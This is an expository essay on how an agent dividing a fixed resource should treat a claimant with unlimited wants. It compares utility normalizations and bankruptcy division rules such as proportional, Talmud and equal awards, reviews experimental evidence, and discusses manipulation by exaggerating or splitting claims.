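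That defense fails if the scale has no upper limit. The next table extends the scale to larger amounts, again with every amount equally likely, and shows how many times as much a unit counts for Ana as for Cleo.

| Largest amount considered | Range normalization | Variance normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 178 |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 5.6 million |

As the limit rises, the weight of Cleo's utility approaches zero. At zero, the agent would have no reason to give her even the 20 units that Ana and Ben can't use. This is arbitrary dismissal, and it violates Strong Pareto. The satiable person who needs 100 units would keep a range of 100 and a positive weight. When there are only 100 units to divide, that person and Cleo want the same thing, yet the agent would ignore Cleo because of her preferences about amounts that neither could receive.

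Variance normalization can give Cleo some weight if very large amounts are improbable enough. Suppose there is no upper limit on the number of units, but the chance of getting more than x units is e^(−x/100). Cleo's standard deviation is then 100, and a unit counts about 21 times as much for Ana as for her. Range normalization doesn't use probabilities, so it still gives Cleo no weight.

*Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber 2021) suggests a method that doesn't need a best option. It scales utility functions so that everyone gains the same amount from a little more consumption at the poverty line. Suppose the line is 10 units, and Cleo shares 100 units with someone whose utility is log(1 + x). The other person gains more than Cleo from each unit below the line and less from each unit above it, so they get 10 units and Cleo gets 90. With 1,000 units, they would still get 10. This protects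 people from poverty if they have diminishing returns, but Cleo gets nearly everything above the line. The method also doesn't work for Ana if the line is above 20 units, because she gains nothing there.

### Who chooses the options?

Even with a finite list, options that nobody would choose can decide the outcome. Suppose Ana gets 20 units whatever happens, and the agent is deciding whether to give Ben 60 and Cleo 20 or Ben 10 and Cleo 70. After range normalization, the two divisions tie. Each of the wasteful options below is worse than both of them for at least one person and better for nobody, yet adding one breaks the tie.

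| Wasteful option added | Score for Ben 60, Cleo 20 | Score for Ben 10, Cleo 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Ben 10, Cleo 0 | 1.29 | 1 |
| Ben 0, Cleo 20 | 1 | 1.17 |

Adding an option in which Cleo gets nothing widens her range from 50 to 70 units, so each of her units counts for less. Adding one in which Ben gets nothing does the same to him. Someone who wanted to favor Cleo could therefore add a terrible option for Ben to the list.

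Arrow criticized range normalization for this in 1951. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, avoid the problem by measuring each person's range only over options that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off. Both wasteful options then drop out, and the tie remains. If the agent considers every way to divide the 100 units, Cleo's range becomes 80, because every efficient division gives her at least the 20 units that Ana and Ben can't use. The result is still 20, 60 and 20. But this method also needs a finite range, and it still depends on which efficient options are available. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no normalization can both respect unanimous preferences and be independent of irrelevant alternatives unless one person is a dictator.

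The agent could normalize separately for each decision, using only the options then available. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this a narrow method, and show that it can lead in circles. Consider three divisions:

| Division | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| B | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 80 |

When there are only two options, each person's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the agent follows the majority. Suppose it serves Ana, Ben and Cleo. Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. If the agent faces the choices one pair at a time, it could switch from C to B, then to A, then back to C, and repeat this indefinitely.

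A broad method instead uses one scale for all the decisions the agent might face, weighted by how likely they are. This avoids the circle and allows some decisions to matter more to one person than to another. It also makes today's weights depend on remote possibilities. Suppose an agent nearly always divides 100 units, but one decision in a thousand involves a million. Cleo's average range is then about 1,100 units, so her weight is an eleventh of what it would be if every decision involved 100. She may be compensated in the rare decision, where nearly all of the million units would go to her, but if that decision never comes, she gets nothing in return for the influence she lost.

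Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the decision-maker's prior probabilities, those it had before seeing any evidence, so that the weights don't change as it learns. They accept that this would be hard in practice. The method also gives a great deal of power to whoever sets those probabilities. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who is free to pick the relevant options could justify almost any decision. Their axioms allow two lists, either the options available now or every option possible in the setting. This prevents the planner from choosing a list to justify a particular decision, but someone still has to decide what the setting includes. Cleo's weight is one hundredth if the setting ends at 100 units, and may be close to zero if it includes everything the agent might ever control.

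### Should everyone have an equal say?

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that equal say is the right aim, even if a suitable scale exists, because a simple system such as a digital thermostat might get as much weight as a complex mind. Suppose the thermostat needs 1 unit to keep a room at the right temperature. On a scale from 0 to 1, that unit takes the thermostat from 0 to 1, while each unit Ana receives raises her score by only 0.05, so the agent serves the thermostat first.

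The natural reply is to decide who counts as a claimant before normalizing anyone's utility. That would exclude the thermostat but leave difficult intermediate cases, and Shulman and Bostrom think settling them might require investigating the psychological features that give preferences their strength. If weight keeps rising with psychological complexity, a mind far more complex than a human's could get far more weight, and capture would be possible again.

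Equal say also ignores how strongly people feel. We normally judge the strength of a desire partly by the emotion that comes with it, but normalization uses only people's choices. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the example of a rich person and a poor person facing small gambles over a dollar. If the only question is who gets the dollar, both have a range of 1, although the dollar probably matters more to the poor person. Including larger gains and losses on the scale helps in that case, since a dollar is then a small part of either person's range. It doesn't help when one person feels everything more intensely than another, because multiplying all of someone's feelings by ten leaves their choices unchanged.

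Defenders of range normalization can reply that this is deliberate. Fleurbaey and Zuber report that its advocates have often presented it as a principle of fairness that counts everyone's best option equally, even if some people enjoy theirs more than others do. That seems reasonable for deciding how much say citizens should have, but it is harder to accept when one person's worst option is torture and another's is a dull afternoon.

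Shulman and Bostrom's remaining objection is about bargaining power. Suppose Cleo could get 40 units by refusing to cooperate. An agent that gives everyone an equal say offers her 20, so she has no reason to agree. Weights based on what each party could get in a negotiation would solve this, and some bargaining solutions are also unaffected by the scale of anyone's utility. Super-beneficiaries would then get no more than their bargaining power allowed. But Shulman and Bostrom think this approach comes dangerously close to "might makes right". It also gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable whatever they can offer in return.

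### Moral theories with enormous stakes

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true faces much the same problem, with theories in place of claimants. One popular approach multiplies the value each theory gives an option by the probability that the theory is true, then adds up the results. Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner deciding whether to give money to an effective charity or to family.

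| Theory | Probability | Value of giving to charity | Value of giving to family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Family first | 60% | 40 | 60 |
| Expected value | | 424 | 40 |

Charity comes out far ahead, although the winner thinks the family-first theory is more likely to be true. If we rescale each theory so that its better option scores 1 and its worse option 0, family scores 0.6 and charity 0.4. As with Cleo, the answer depends on a scale that the theories don't provide.

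Even a very unlikely moral theory can outweigh the others if the stakes it assigns are high enough. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.9999 percent sure of utilitarianism but puts the remaining 0.0001 percent on a theory that makes lying wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two theories agree on the value of a life, that small probability is enough to make lying wrong even to save billions of people. This problem arises with finite stakes, so it is separate from the paradoxes of infinite value.

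Range normalization doesn't reliably prevent this. Suppose Sophie gives a 1 percent probability to an absolute ban on lying and 99 percent to a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and Sophie could save her family by lying. Range normalization makes a lie as bad on the absolutist theory as the difference between the best and worst outcomes on the utilitarian one. If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, that difference is worth 20 billion lives. Even if Sophie gave the absolutist theory a probability of only 0.000001 percent, its ban would count for as much as 200 lives, and she shouldn't lie. Variance normalization gives the absolutist theory less weight, because that theory sorts almost all options into two groups, while the utilitarian theory gives most options values much closer together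 than its extremes.

Makins would replace the values each theory assigns to options with how much the person would desire each option if the theory were true. Someone might care about a grave moral wrong, but not 10¹⁰⁰ times as much as about a life. An agent serving several people could similarly decide how much it cares about satisfying each of them, but that would amount to choosing Harsanyi's weights directly.

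The case for equal say may be weaker for moral theories than for people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so a theory's high stakes should be represented as they are. Cleo and Ana can both complain of unfair treatment, so an agent has reason to limit how far either one's scale can dominate the other's, even if it would let a high-stakes moral theory prevail.

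## What do fair-division rules give to an unlimited claim?

An agent that adds up utilities needs a common scale, and Cleo's share depends heavily on which scale it picks. Courts that wind up bankrupt companies avoid this problem by considering only how much the company owes each creditor. An agent could divide its 100 units the same way, without measuring anyone's satisfaction.

### Claims and wishes

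In *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (2014), Thomson traces the formal study of such rules to Barry O'Neill, who circulated *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* as a working paper in 1980 and published it in 1982. In O'Neill's model, several people have claims on an estate too small to cover them all. A rule must hand out the whole estate, and nobody can receive a negative amount or more than they claim.

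These conditions already prevent one kind of unfairness to Cleo, because the agent can't leave units unused when she claims them. If Ana claims 20 units and Ben claims 60, they get at most 80 between them, so every rule gives Cleo the remaining 20 as long as she claims at least that many.

A claim in this model is an entitlement, such as a debt or a promise, and it may have little to do with what the claimant wants. A later paper, *Networks of Rights in Conflict* (O'Neill, 2014), mentions a person who dies after promising the heirs more than the total estate. O'Neill objects to the common view that rights can't really conflict, and that at least one of the heirs must therefore be mistaken, because it leads to extreme outcomes in which some people get nothing.

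Suppose Ana has a contract for 20 units of computing time, Ben has one for 60 and Cleo has one for 30. The contracts add up to 110, so the agent is 10 units short. Cleo would still like infinitely many units, but her claim is only for 30. The four rules described below would give her between 26.7 and 30 units, so an insatiable claimant is no harder to handle than any other.

Problems arise if the agent treats wanting something as a claim to it. Whether any wish deserves that status is a separate moral question. Suppose Ana claims 20 units, Ben 60, and Cleo some larger number, c, which she can raise as high as she likes.

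### Four ways to share a shortage

Each of the best-known rules makes something equal, but they disagree about what it should be.

- **Proportional:** everyone gets the same fraction of their claim. Aristotle defended this idea, and most bankruptcy law follows it for creditors of the same rank.
- **Constrained equal awards:** everyone gets the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim. A person with claim d receives the smaller of d and λ, where λ is whatever number makes the awards add up to the estate.
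- **Constrained equal losses:** everyone falls short of their claim by the same amount, except that nobody gets less than zero. A person with claim d receives d − λ, or nothing if that is negative.
- **Talmud rule:** if the estate is no more than half of all the claims, the agent applies constrained equal awards to half of each claim. If it is more, everyone gets half their claim, and the agent divides the rest by applying constrained equal losses to the other halves.

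The medieval scholar Maimonides used equal awards for dividing estates. He seems to have had equal losses in mind for a different problem, which Schecter (2012) describes in *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors*. If every bidder at an auction backs out, the seller loses the amount of the highest bid, and Maimonides held that the bidders must cover that loss equally.

The table shows what Ana, Ben and Cleo get, in that order, as Cleo's claim grows.

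| Rule | Cleo claims 40 | Cleo claims 100 | Cleo claims 160 | Cleo claims 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal losses | 13.3, 53.3, 33.3 | 0, 30, 70 | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 100 |
| Proportional | 16.7, 50, 33.3 | 11.1, 33.3, 55.6 | 8.3, 25, 66.7 | 1.9, 5.6, 92.6 |
| Talmud | 13.3, 53.3, 33.3 | 10, 30, 60 | 10, 30, 60 | 10, 30, 60 |
| Equal awards | 20, 40, 40 | 20, 40, 40 | 20, 40, 40 | 20, 40, 40 |

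The equal-losses rule lets a growing claim take over the estate fastest. When Cleo raises her claim by one unit, the total shortfall also grows by one unit. Once Ana's share has fallen to zero, Ben and Cleo split that extra loss equally, so half a unit moves from Ben to Cleo. A claim of 160 is enough for Cleo to take the whole estate.

Under the proportional rule, Cleo's share grows more slowly, but it keeps growing as she claims more. She gets 99 of the 100 units by claiming 7,920, and no finite claim gets her all of them. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) acknowledges that proportional division may hurt people with small claims when claims differ greatly, and proposes a family of rules that compromise between it and equal division. Even a crude compromise, such as averaging the results of the proportional and equal-awards rules, would guarantee Ana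 at least 10 units and Ben at least 20, however much Cleo claimed.

### The contested garment

The Talmud rule looks contrived, and nobody set out to design it. It is a modern solution to an ancient puzzle. In a case from the Talmud, the compendium of Jewish law, a man dies owing 100 to one creditor, 200 to a second and 300 to a third. The text says how to divide estates of three different sizes:

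| Estate | Owed 100 | Owed 200 | Owed 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |

The first row looks like equal division, the last looks like proportional division, and the middle row fits neither. An 11th-century commentator wrote that his predecessors had discussed the passage at length without making sense of it. A modern scholar suggested that the numbers contain a copying error.

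In the 1980s, the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found an explanation in another part of the Talmud. Two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half, and the Talmud awards them three quarters and one quarter. According to the commentator Rashi, the person who claims half concedes that the other half belongs to their opponent. Only the remaining half is in dispute, so they split it equally.

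Aumann and Maschler noticed that every pair of creditors in the puzzle divides its joint award in this way. In the middle row, the first two creditors have 125 between them. The one owed 100 concedes 25 to the other, and the one owed 200 concedes nothing. Splitting the disputed 100 equally gives them 50 and 75, the amounts in the Talmud. Schecter reports their theorem that every such problem has exactly one division that works this way for all pairs. The Talmud rule always produces that division.

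Suppose Cleo claims 1,000 units and Ben claims 60, but there are only 90 to divide. Ben concedes the 30 he doesn't claim, and Cleo concedes nothing. They split the other 60 equally, so Ben gets 30 and Cleo gets 60. If Cleo claimed a million, the result would be the same, because she would still concede nothing and Ben would still concede 30. Under this reasoning, raising a claim above the total available doesn't increase the claimant's share.

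The political scientist Marek Kaminski found a physical version of the rule. Each claimant has a glass vessel that holds their claim, with half the volume at the bottom and half at the top, joined by a thin stem. The vessels are all the same height, and a tube connects them at the base. When the estate is poured in as liquid, it settles at the same level in every vessel. If the estate is 100 units, 10 fill Ana's lower half, 30 fill Ben's, and the other 60 go into Cleo's. If Cleo's claim were larger, all the vessels would have to be taller, and the liquid would have to rise further to reach the upper halves of Ana's and Ben's, but the 100 units would be divided the same way.

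O'Neill's procedure is quite different but happens to produce the same numbers here. The claimants arrive in random order, and the agent gives each one their full claim until the estate runs out. If Cleo claims at least 100 units, she takes everything that remains when she arrives. Averaging over the six possible orders gives Ana 10 units, Ben 30 and Cleo 60.

### Claims larger than the estate

Claims truncation reduces any claim larger than the estate to the size of the estate. The Talmud rule and constrained equal awards produce the same division whether or not the agent truncates the claims first. So with 100 units to divide, Cleo gets no more by claiming 1,000 than by claiming 100. Her award stops growing even before that, at a claim of 90 under the Talmud rule and 40 under constrained equal awards.

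The other two rules don't have this property, but an agent could truncate the claims before applying either rule. Cleo would then get at most 55.6 units under the proportional rule and 70 under equal losses. Truncation limits how much one claimant can take, but it doesn't guarantee anyone else a decent share, since Ana still gets nothing under equal losses.

*On Bankruptcy Game Theoretic Interval Rules* (2013) repeats the usual argument for truncation, that a claim to more than the whole estate may be unreasonable. It also sets out a theorem by Curiel, Maschler and Tijs that gives a deeper reason. The theorem says that a rule ignores the part of a claim above the estate if and only if its awards depend only on what each group of claimants is guaranteed, meaning whatever would be left for the group after everyone outside it received their full claims. Cleo is guaranteed 20 units on her own,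 40 together with Ana, and 80 together with Ben. If she claims 100 or more, Ana and Ben are guaranteed nothing, either separately or together. Raising her claim from 100 to 1,000 therefore changes none of these amounts.

The argument for truncating each claim to the amount available won't persuade someone who thinks the size of a debt matters in itself. Suppose a bankrupt firm has $100 left and owes one creditor $100 and another $10,000. After truncation both claims are $100, so any rule that treats equal claims equally gives each creditor $50. The second creditor lent a hundred times as much and may reasonably feel cheated.

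That objection seems strong for debts, because the second creditor handed over another $9,900. It seems weak for wishes, because Cleo contributes nothing more by claiming 1,000 units instead of 100, and the agent can't give her the extra 900 anyway.

Truncation also makes the division depend on what counts as the estate. Suppose Cleo claims 1,000 and the 100 units arrive in two batches of 50. Under the Talmud rule, the first batch gives the claimants 10, 20 and 20 units. After the agent subtracts those awards from their claims, the second batch gives them 5, 20 and 25. Their totals are 15, 40 and 45 units, whereas a single batch of 100 would have given them 10, 30 and 60. An AI system that divides computing time by the hour would therefore get different results from one that divides it by the month.

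If each batch is a single unit, nearly every claim is larger than the batch, so truncation makes the claims equal. Any rule that treats equal claims equally then divides each unit equally among all three people until Ana has almost everything she claimed, and then between Ben and Cleo. The result is very close to 20, 40 and 40, the division under constrained equal awards.

*Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) considers rules that give consistent answers when the estate arrives in stages, when it shrinks after the agent has divided it, and when some claimants take their awards and leave. It proves that the only such rules that also ignore the excess part of a claim are the equal-awards rule and versions of it that favor certain claimants through fixed weights or priorities. An agent that wants all these properties and has no reason to favor anyone must therefore use equal awards.

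### When the estate grows

The Talmud rule gives Ana and Ben only limited protection. It seems reasonable when the estate is 100 units, but the limits are clear with a larger estate. The table shows the division each rule approaches as Cleo's claim grows without limit.

| Rule | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 1,000 |
| Equal losses | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 1,000 |
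| Equal losses after truncation | 0, 30, 70 | 0, 30, 970 |
| Talmud | 10, 30, 60 | 10, 30, 960 |
| Proportional after truncation | 11.1, 33.3, 55.6 | 18.5, 55.6, 925.9 |
| Equal awards | 20, 40, 40 | 20, 60, 920 |

Under the Talmud rule, Ana never gets more than 10 of the 20 units that would satisfy her, even when there are a thousand to divide. She gets more only when Cleo is less than 10 units short of her own full claim, which never happens if Cleo's claim has no limit. If Cleo claims exactly 1,000 units, Ana gets more than 10 only once the estate exceeds 1,050. Equal awards satisfies both Ana and Ben once there are 140 units, and gives everything beyond that to Cleo.

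Thomson describes a property that accounts for this difference. It requires the agent to pay a person in full if the estate could pay everyone once all larger claims were reduced to the size of that person's claim. With 100 units, Ana's claim of 20 qualifies, because three claims of 20 total 60. Ben's claim of 60 doesn't, because claims of 20, 60 and 60 total 140. Constrained equal awards is the only rule that has this property and also gives consistent answers when the estate shrinks.

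An agent can also choose how much of a small claim to protect. A family of rules generalizes the Talmud rule by replacing its one half with a fraction θ from 0 to 1. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) notes that θ = 0 gives equal losses, θ = ½ gives the Talmud rule, and θ = 1 gives equal awards. If there are 100 units to divide and Cleo's claim is extremely large, she gets 100 units at θ = 0, 80 at θ = ¼, 60 at θ = ½ and 40 at θ = 1. Any θ above zero prevents her from taking everything, but the mathematics doesn't determine which value is fair.

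### Which rules people choose

Most people prefer the proportional rule, at least when the claims are genuine. In *Fairness in bankruptcy situations*, Cappelen, Luttens and colleagues (2015) had 109 students in Norway earn claims by doing small tasks, such as adding numbers or finding scrambled words, for five imaginary firms. Three of each student's firms then went bankrupt, with 35, 50 or 65 percent of the money left. Other students with no stake in the result acted as arbitrators and divided what remained between two claimants, who received real money.

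Cappelen and colleagues estimated from 426 decisions that 85.4 percent of the arbitrators favored proportional division, 11.5 percent favored equal losses and 3.1 percent favored equal awards. They found no sign that anyone followed the Talmud rule. These estimates come from a statistical model that allows for error, and individual decisions varied considerably. In about one in seven decisions, the arbitrator gave a claimant more than the amount claimed or gave the smaller claimant the larger award.

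A survey by Bosmans and Schokkaert (2009), *Equality preference in the claims problem*, provides fairly direct evidence about truncation. They asked 548 students in Belgium and Germany to divide money in nine problems. Half of the students were told that the claimants were owners of a firm that couldn't pay their agreed salaries, and the rest that they were retirees whose pensions the government could no longer afford.

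In one problem, the claims were €1,500, €2,000 and €2,500, and only €1,500 was available. Truncating each claim to the amount available makes all three €1,500, so any rule that ignores the excess and treats equal claims equally must give each person €500. Only 7 percent of students chose that division in the firm version and 14 percent in the pension version. The proportional division of €375, €500 and €625 was the most popular, chosen by 54 and 43 percent respectively.

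Across all nine problems, 36 percent of students in the firm version and 19 percent in the pension version chose the proportional division every time. No student followed equal awards or the Talmud rule every time, and most didn't follow any single rule. Many divided the money more equally when there was less of it or when the claims were more unequal, and they tended to avoid leaving anyone with nothing. Some wrote that they wanted everyone to have a minimum income. When pension claims were €500, €2,000 and €3,500 and only €1,500 was available, 32 percent chose a more equal division than the proportional one, compared with 10 percent in the firm version.

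Gächter and Riedl (2006), in *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, also found that people moved away from proportionality when claims were very unequal. They asked 59 students in Vienna how a neutral arbitrator should divide 2,050 units between two people whose claims, based on past performance, added up to more than that. With claims of 1,640 and 850, the average answer gave the better performer 65.2 percent, almost exactly the proportional share of 65.9 percent. With claims of 1,980 and 510, the average was 75.4 percent, below the proportional share of 79.5 percent and very close to what the equal-awards rule would give.

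Gächter and Riedl described the rules to another group and asked for a ranking. Proportional division came first for 27 of 31 students given the less unequal claims and for 19 of 29 given the more unequal ones. Thomson reports a similar result from Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti, who had people choose between the proportional, equal-awards and equal-losses rules. A large majority settled on the proportional rule, although the strength of that preference varied with how the researchers described the situation.

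People behaved differently when their own money was at stake. Gächter and Riedl had 40 pairs of students compete in a general-knowledge quiz for claims of the same sizes. Most pairs then learned that there wasn't enough money to pay their claims and had 15 minutes to agree on a division, or both would get nothing. The quiz winners got 57.3 percent on average with the less unequal claims and 58.5 percent with the more unequal ones, both well below the proportional share. The claims made some difference, since every pair that reached an agreement in a control group without claims split the money equally. But the claims no longer guaranteed anyone a payment, and the quiz winner had as much to lose from a failed negotiation as the loser did.

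These studies don't show that people would accept capture by Cleo. Participants divided money in response to work, contributions or past performance, and nobody had a large claim simply because they wanted a lot. The claims were also much closer in size. The largest in Bosmans and Schokkaert's survey was seven times the smallest, whereas a claim of 1,000 for Cleo would be fifty times Ana's. People already shift toward equal division at much smaller ratios, so their support for proportional division would probably weaken further in a case like Cleo's.

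### Dividing by preference

An agent that doesn't think anyone is entitled to more than anyone else can ask each person how much they want instead of using claims. Sprumont (1991) studied this version in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*. A person's preference is single-peaked if they like one amount best, the peak, and like amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. In Sprumont's example, a group shares a fixed amount of work, and each member is paid in proportion to the work they do. Each has an ideal workload, and these ideals may add up to more or less than the work available.

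Cleo fits this definition. Her peak is the whole estate, since she likes every additional unit and can't get more than there is. Ana's peak is 20 and Ben's is 60, as long as they would slightly prefer not to have units they can't use, perhaps because storing them is a nuisance.

Sprumont looked for a rule with three properties:

- **Efficiency:** if the peaks add up to more than the total, nobody gets more than their peak. If they add up to less, nobody gets less than their peak.
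- **Strategy-proofness:** nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want, whatever the others report.
- **Anonymity:** if people swap preferences, they also swap shares, so nobody's name matters.

Sprumont proved that only the uniform rule has all three properties. When people together want more than there is, the rule sets a ceiling, and each person gets the smaller of their peak and the ceiling. When they want less than there is, it sets a floor, and each person gets the larger of their peak and the floor. The ceiling or floor is chosen so that the shares add up to the total. Sprumont also showed that the theorem holds if anonymity is replaced with the requirement that nobody prefers someone else's share to their own.

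For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the ceiling is 40, so they get 20, 40 and 40 units. Constrained equal awards gives the same division if peaks replace claims. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms of their utilities does too, but the uniform rule doesn't use utility numbers.

To prove that no other division works, Sprumont first shows that efficiency and strategy-proofness leave each person with a menu, a range of amounts that depends only on what the others report. The person gets whichever amount on the menu is closest to their peak. They can't gain by lying, because that wouldn't change the menu and the truth already gets them the best amount on it.

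Anonymity then determines the menus. Suppose all three people want all 100 units. Their preferences are identical, so each must get 33.3, which is therefore the most Ana's menu offers. Now suppose Ana wants only 20. That amount is on her menu, so she gets it, and Ben and Cleo split the other 80 equally because their preferences are still identical. Ben's menu therefore stops at 40. If he says he wants 60 instead of 100, he still gets 40, and so does Cleo.

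Under the uniform rule, Cleo can get more than 40 units if the others want less. If Ana wanted only 10 units and Ben only 20, they would get exactly that, and Cleo would get the other 70. She gets at least as much as anyone else, plus whatever the others don't want. Someone who wanted exactly 100 units would get the same share in her place, so the limit on her share doesn't penalize her for being insatiable.

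The uniform rule ignores how much people gain from what they get. Ben and Cleo would still get 40 each if a unit were worth a hundred times as much to Cleo as to Ben, or a hundredth as much. Sprumont's efficiency condition rules out waste, but it doesn't direct units to whoever benefits most. A rule that did would have to compare Cleo's gains with Ben's, and each of them would have a reason to exaggerate their own.

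The theorem also relies on Ana disliking extra units. If her utility is min(x, 20), she is indifferent to units beyond 20. The uniform rule still gives her no reason to lie, but Sprumont's proof that it is the only such rule no longer applies. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of people, so it does not show that the rule is safe from a claimant who appears as several.

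## Can claimants gain by exaggerating or multiplying?

Someone who wants a bigger share can overstate their claim or turn themselves into several claimants. People already multiply their claims with shell companies and duplicate accounts, and software that can copy itself could do this much more easily.

Suppose Ana claims 20 of the 100 units, Ben claims 60 and Cleo claims 100. Cleo could raise her claim to 1,000, divide her claim equally among nine Cleos, or do both. The table shows the total number of units she would get in each case.

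| Rule | One Cleo claims 100 | One Cleo claims 1,000 | Nine Cleos split 100 | Nine Cleos split 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 55.6 | 92.6 | 55.6 | 92.6 |
| Proportional after truncation | 55.6 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 91.8 |
| Equal losses | 70 | 100 | 34.5 | 100 |
| Talmud | 60 | 60 | 50 | 81.8 |
| Equal awards | 40 | 40 | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Under the proportional rule, claimants get more by exaggerating their claims but gain nothing by splitting them among several claimants. The opposite is true under equal awards. Claiming 1,000 gets Cleo nothing extra, but if Cleo splits into nine claimants, there are eleven in total and each gets 9.1 units. The nine Cleos then have 81.8 units between them, and Ana, who used to get everything she wanted, gets less than half of it.

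Truncating the claims doesn't help once Cleo can split into several claimants. If nine Cleos claim 111 units each, truncation lowers each claim to 100, so together they still claim 900.

Under the Talmud rule, Cleo loses 10 units by splitting a claim of 100 but gains almost 22 by splitting a claim of 1,000. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* reports a 2007 theorem by Juan Moreno-Ternero that explains the difference. Claimants can't gain by splitting when the estate is more than half of all the claims, or by merging when it is less than half. The estate of 100 units is 56 percent of the claims in the first case and 9 percent in the second.

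Under the equal-losses rule, splitting a claim backfires because the rule cuts each small claim by as much as Ben's large one. Claimants gain by merging instead. When Cleo claims 100, Ana and Ben get 0 and 30 units if they claim separately, but 40 between them if they make a joint claim of 80.

### Why the proportional rule stands alone

O'Neill proved in 1982 that only the proportional rule is immune to both merging and splitting, given some background conditions. Immunity here means that when several people pool their claims, or one person divides a claim among new and possibly fictitious claimants, their total award never changes. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* lists the conditions:

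- **Efficiency:** the rule hands out the whole estate when claims exceed it.
- **Symmetry:** names don't matter, so equal claims get equal awards.
- **Continuity:** a tiny change in the problem never causes a jump in the awards.
- **Independence of dummy claimants:** adding someone who claims nothing doesn't affect anyone else.

The example shows why the proportional rule is the only candidate. Suppose nine people each claim 20 units. By symmetry, each gets 11.1. If three of them merge into Ben, he must get the 33.3 they had together. The other six still have equal claims, so they get 11.1 each. When five of those six merge into Cleo, she must get 55.6. If Cleo's five merge first and Ben's three second, the same reasoning gives Ben 33.3. Ana therefore gets the remaining 11.1, and the division is proportional. This argument works whenever the claims have a common unit, and continuity extends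 it to all other claims.

Claimants can also manipulate a rule by transferring claims among themselves, without changing the number of claimants. Suppose 100 units are divided by equal awards, and Ana claims 20, Ben 60 and Cleo 100. Ana and Ben get 60 units between them. If Ben signs over 20 units of his claim to Ana, they each claim 40 and get 66.7 in total. In *Coalitional Manipulations and Generalized Proportional Rules*, Ju and Miyagawa (2003) proved that with at least three claimants, only "generalized proportional rules" prevent every group from gaining this way. If a rule must also be efficient, make no negative awards and give nothing to people who claim nothing, only the proportional rules remain. The theorem needs three claimants because two people who trade claims with each other always get the whole estate between them. In *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and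 Generalizations*, Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005) extended the analysis to claims with several dimensions, such as a debt and a medical need.

An agent might care only about immunity to merging or only about immunity to splitting. The economist M. Angeles de Frutos studied the two separately in 1999, and each alone permits more rules than both together. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* describes a family of rules that runs from equal awards through the proportional rule to equal losses. The rules from equal awards to proportional are immune to merging and those from proportional to equal losses are immune to splitting, so only the proportional rule is immune to both.

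### No rule resists both

If O'Neill's conditions hold, an agent that wants immunity to merging and splitting must use the proportional rule, which lets Cleo take nearly everything by claiming more. Giving up immunity to merging doesn't help, even though the worry about Cleo is that she will split.

Suppose a rule hands out all 100 units, never gives a larger claim less than a smaller one, and never lets anyone gain by splitting. Suppose also that Cleo, who claims 6,000 units, splits into a hundred claimants who claim 60 each. Ben also claims 60, so he is one of 101 people with equal claims and gets at most 0.99 units. Ana claims less, so she gets no more than Ben. Cleo's hundred claimants therefore get at least 98 units together. Since Cleo can't gain by splitting, she must also get at least 98 units from a single claim of 6,000.

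A rule based only on the size of claims can't prevent capture through inflated claims without letting someone gain by splitting into several claimants. An agent can avoid both problems only by using other information, such as evidence that a claim is genuine or that two claimants are really one.

### When everyone exaggerates

Cleo's gain from a claim of 1,000 depends on Ana and Ben staying honest. Suppose nobody can claim more than 1,000, and everyone exaggerates as much as is useful to them. Under the proportional rule, Ben and Cleo both claim 1,000. Ana needs to claim only 500, because 500 out of 2,500 gets her the 20 units she wants. Ben and Cleo get 40 each, so the division is the same as equal awards would have produced if all three had been honest.

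This result is nearly general. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* cites a 2012 paper by Itai Ashlagi and colleagues about claimants who can claim any amount up to a shared limit. If the rule is efficient, treats equal claims equally and never gives a larger claim less, every equilibrium without randomization gives each person an equal share of the estate, or the limit if that is smaller. So when people can claim freely, it hardly matters which of these rules the agent announces. The proportional rule also stops being immune to splitting, because Cleo could split into nine claimants who each claim 1,000.

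Courts discourage exaggeration by demanding evidence and punishing fraud. Suppose Cleo has a contract for 30 units. Under the proportional rule, the first false unit she claims raises her award by about 0.66 of a unit, and later ones raise it by less, so a fine of 0.7 of a unit for each false unit would leave her worse off for exaggerating.

If claims require proof, honest people have to pay for it too, and they will claim too little if proof costs more than it brings in. According to *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, the proportional rule can guarantee honesty in every case only if proving a true claim is free. The most forgiving rule for three claimants is the relative of the Talmud rule with θ = ⅓, which keeps everyone honest as long as proving a true claim costs at most a third of a unit per unit claimed and making a false one costs at least two thirds.

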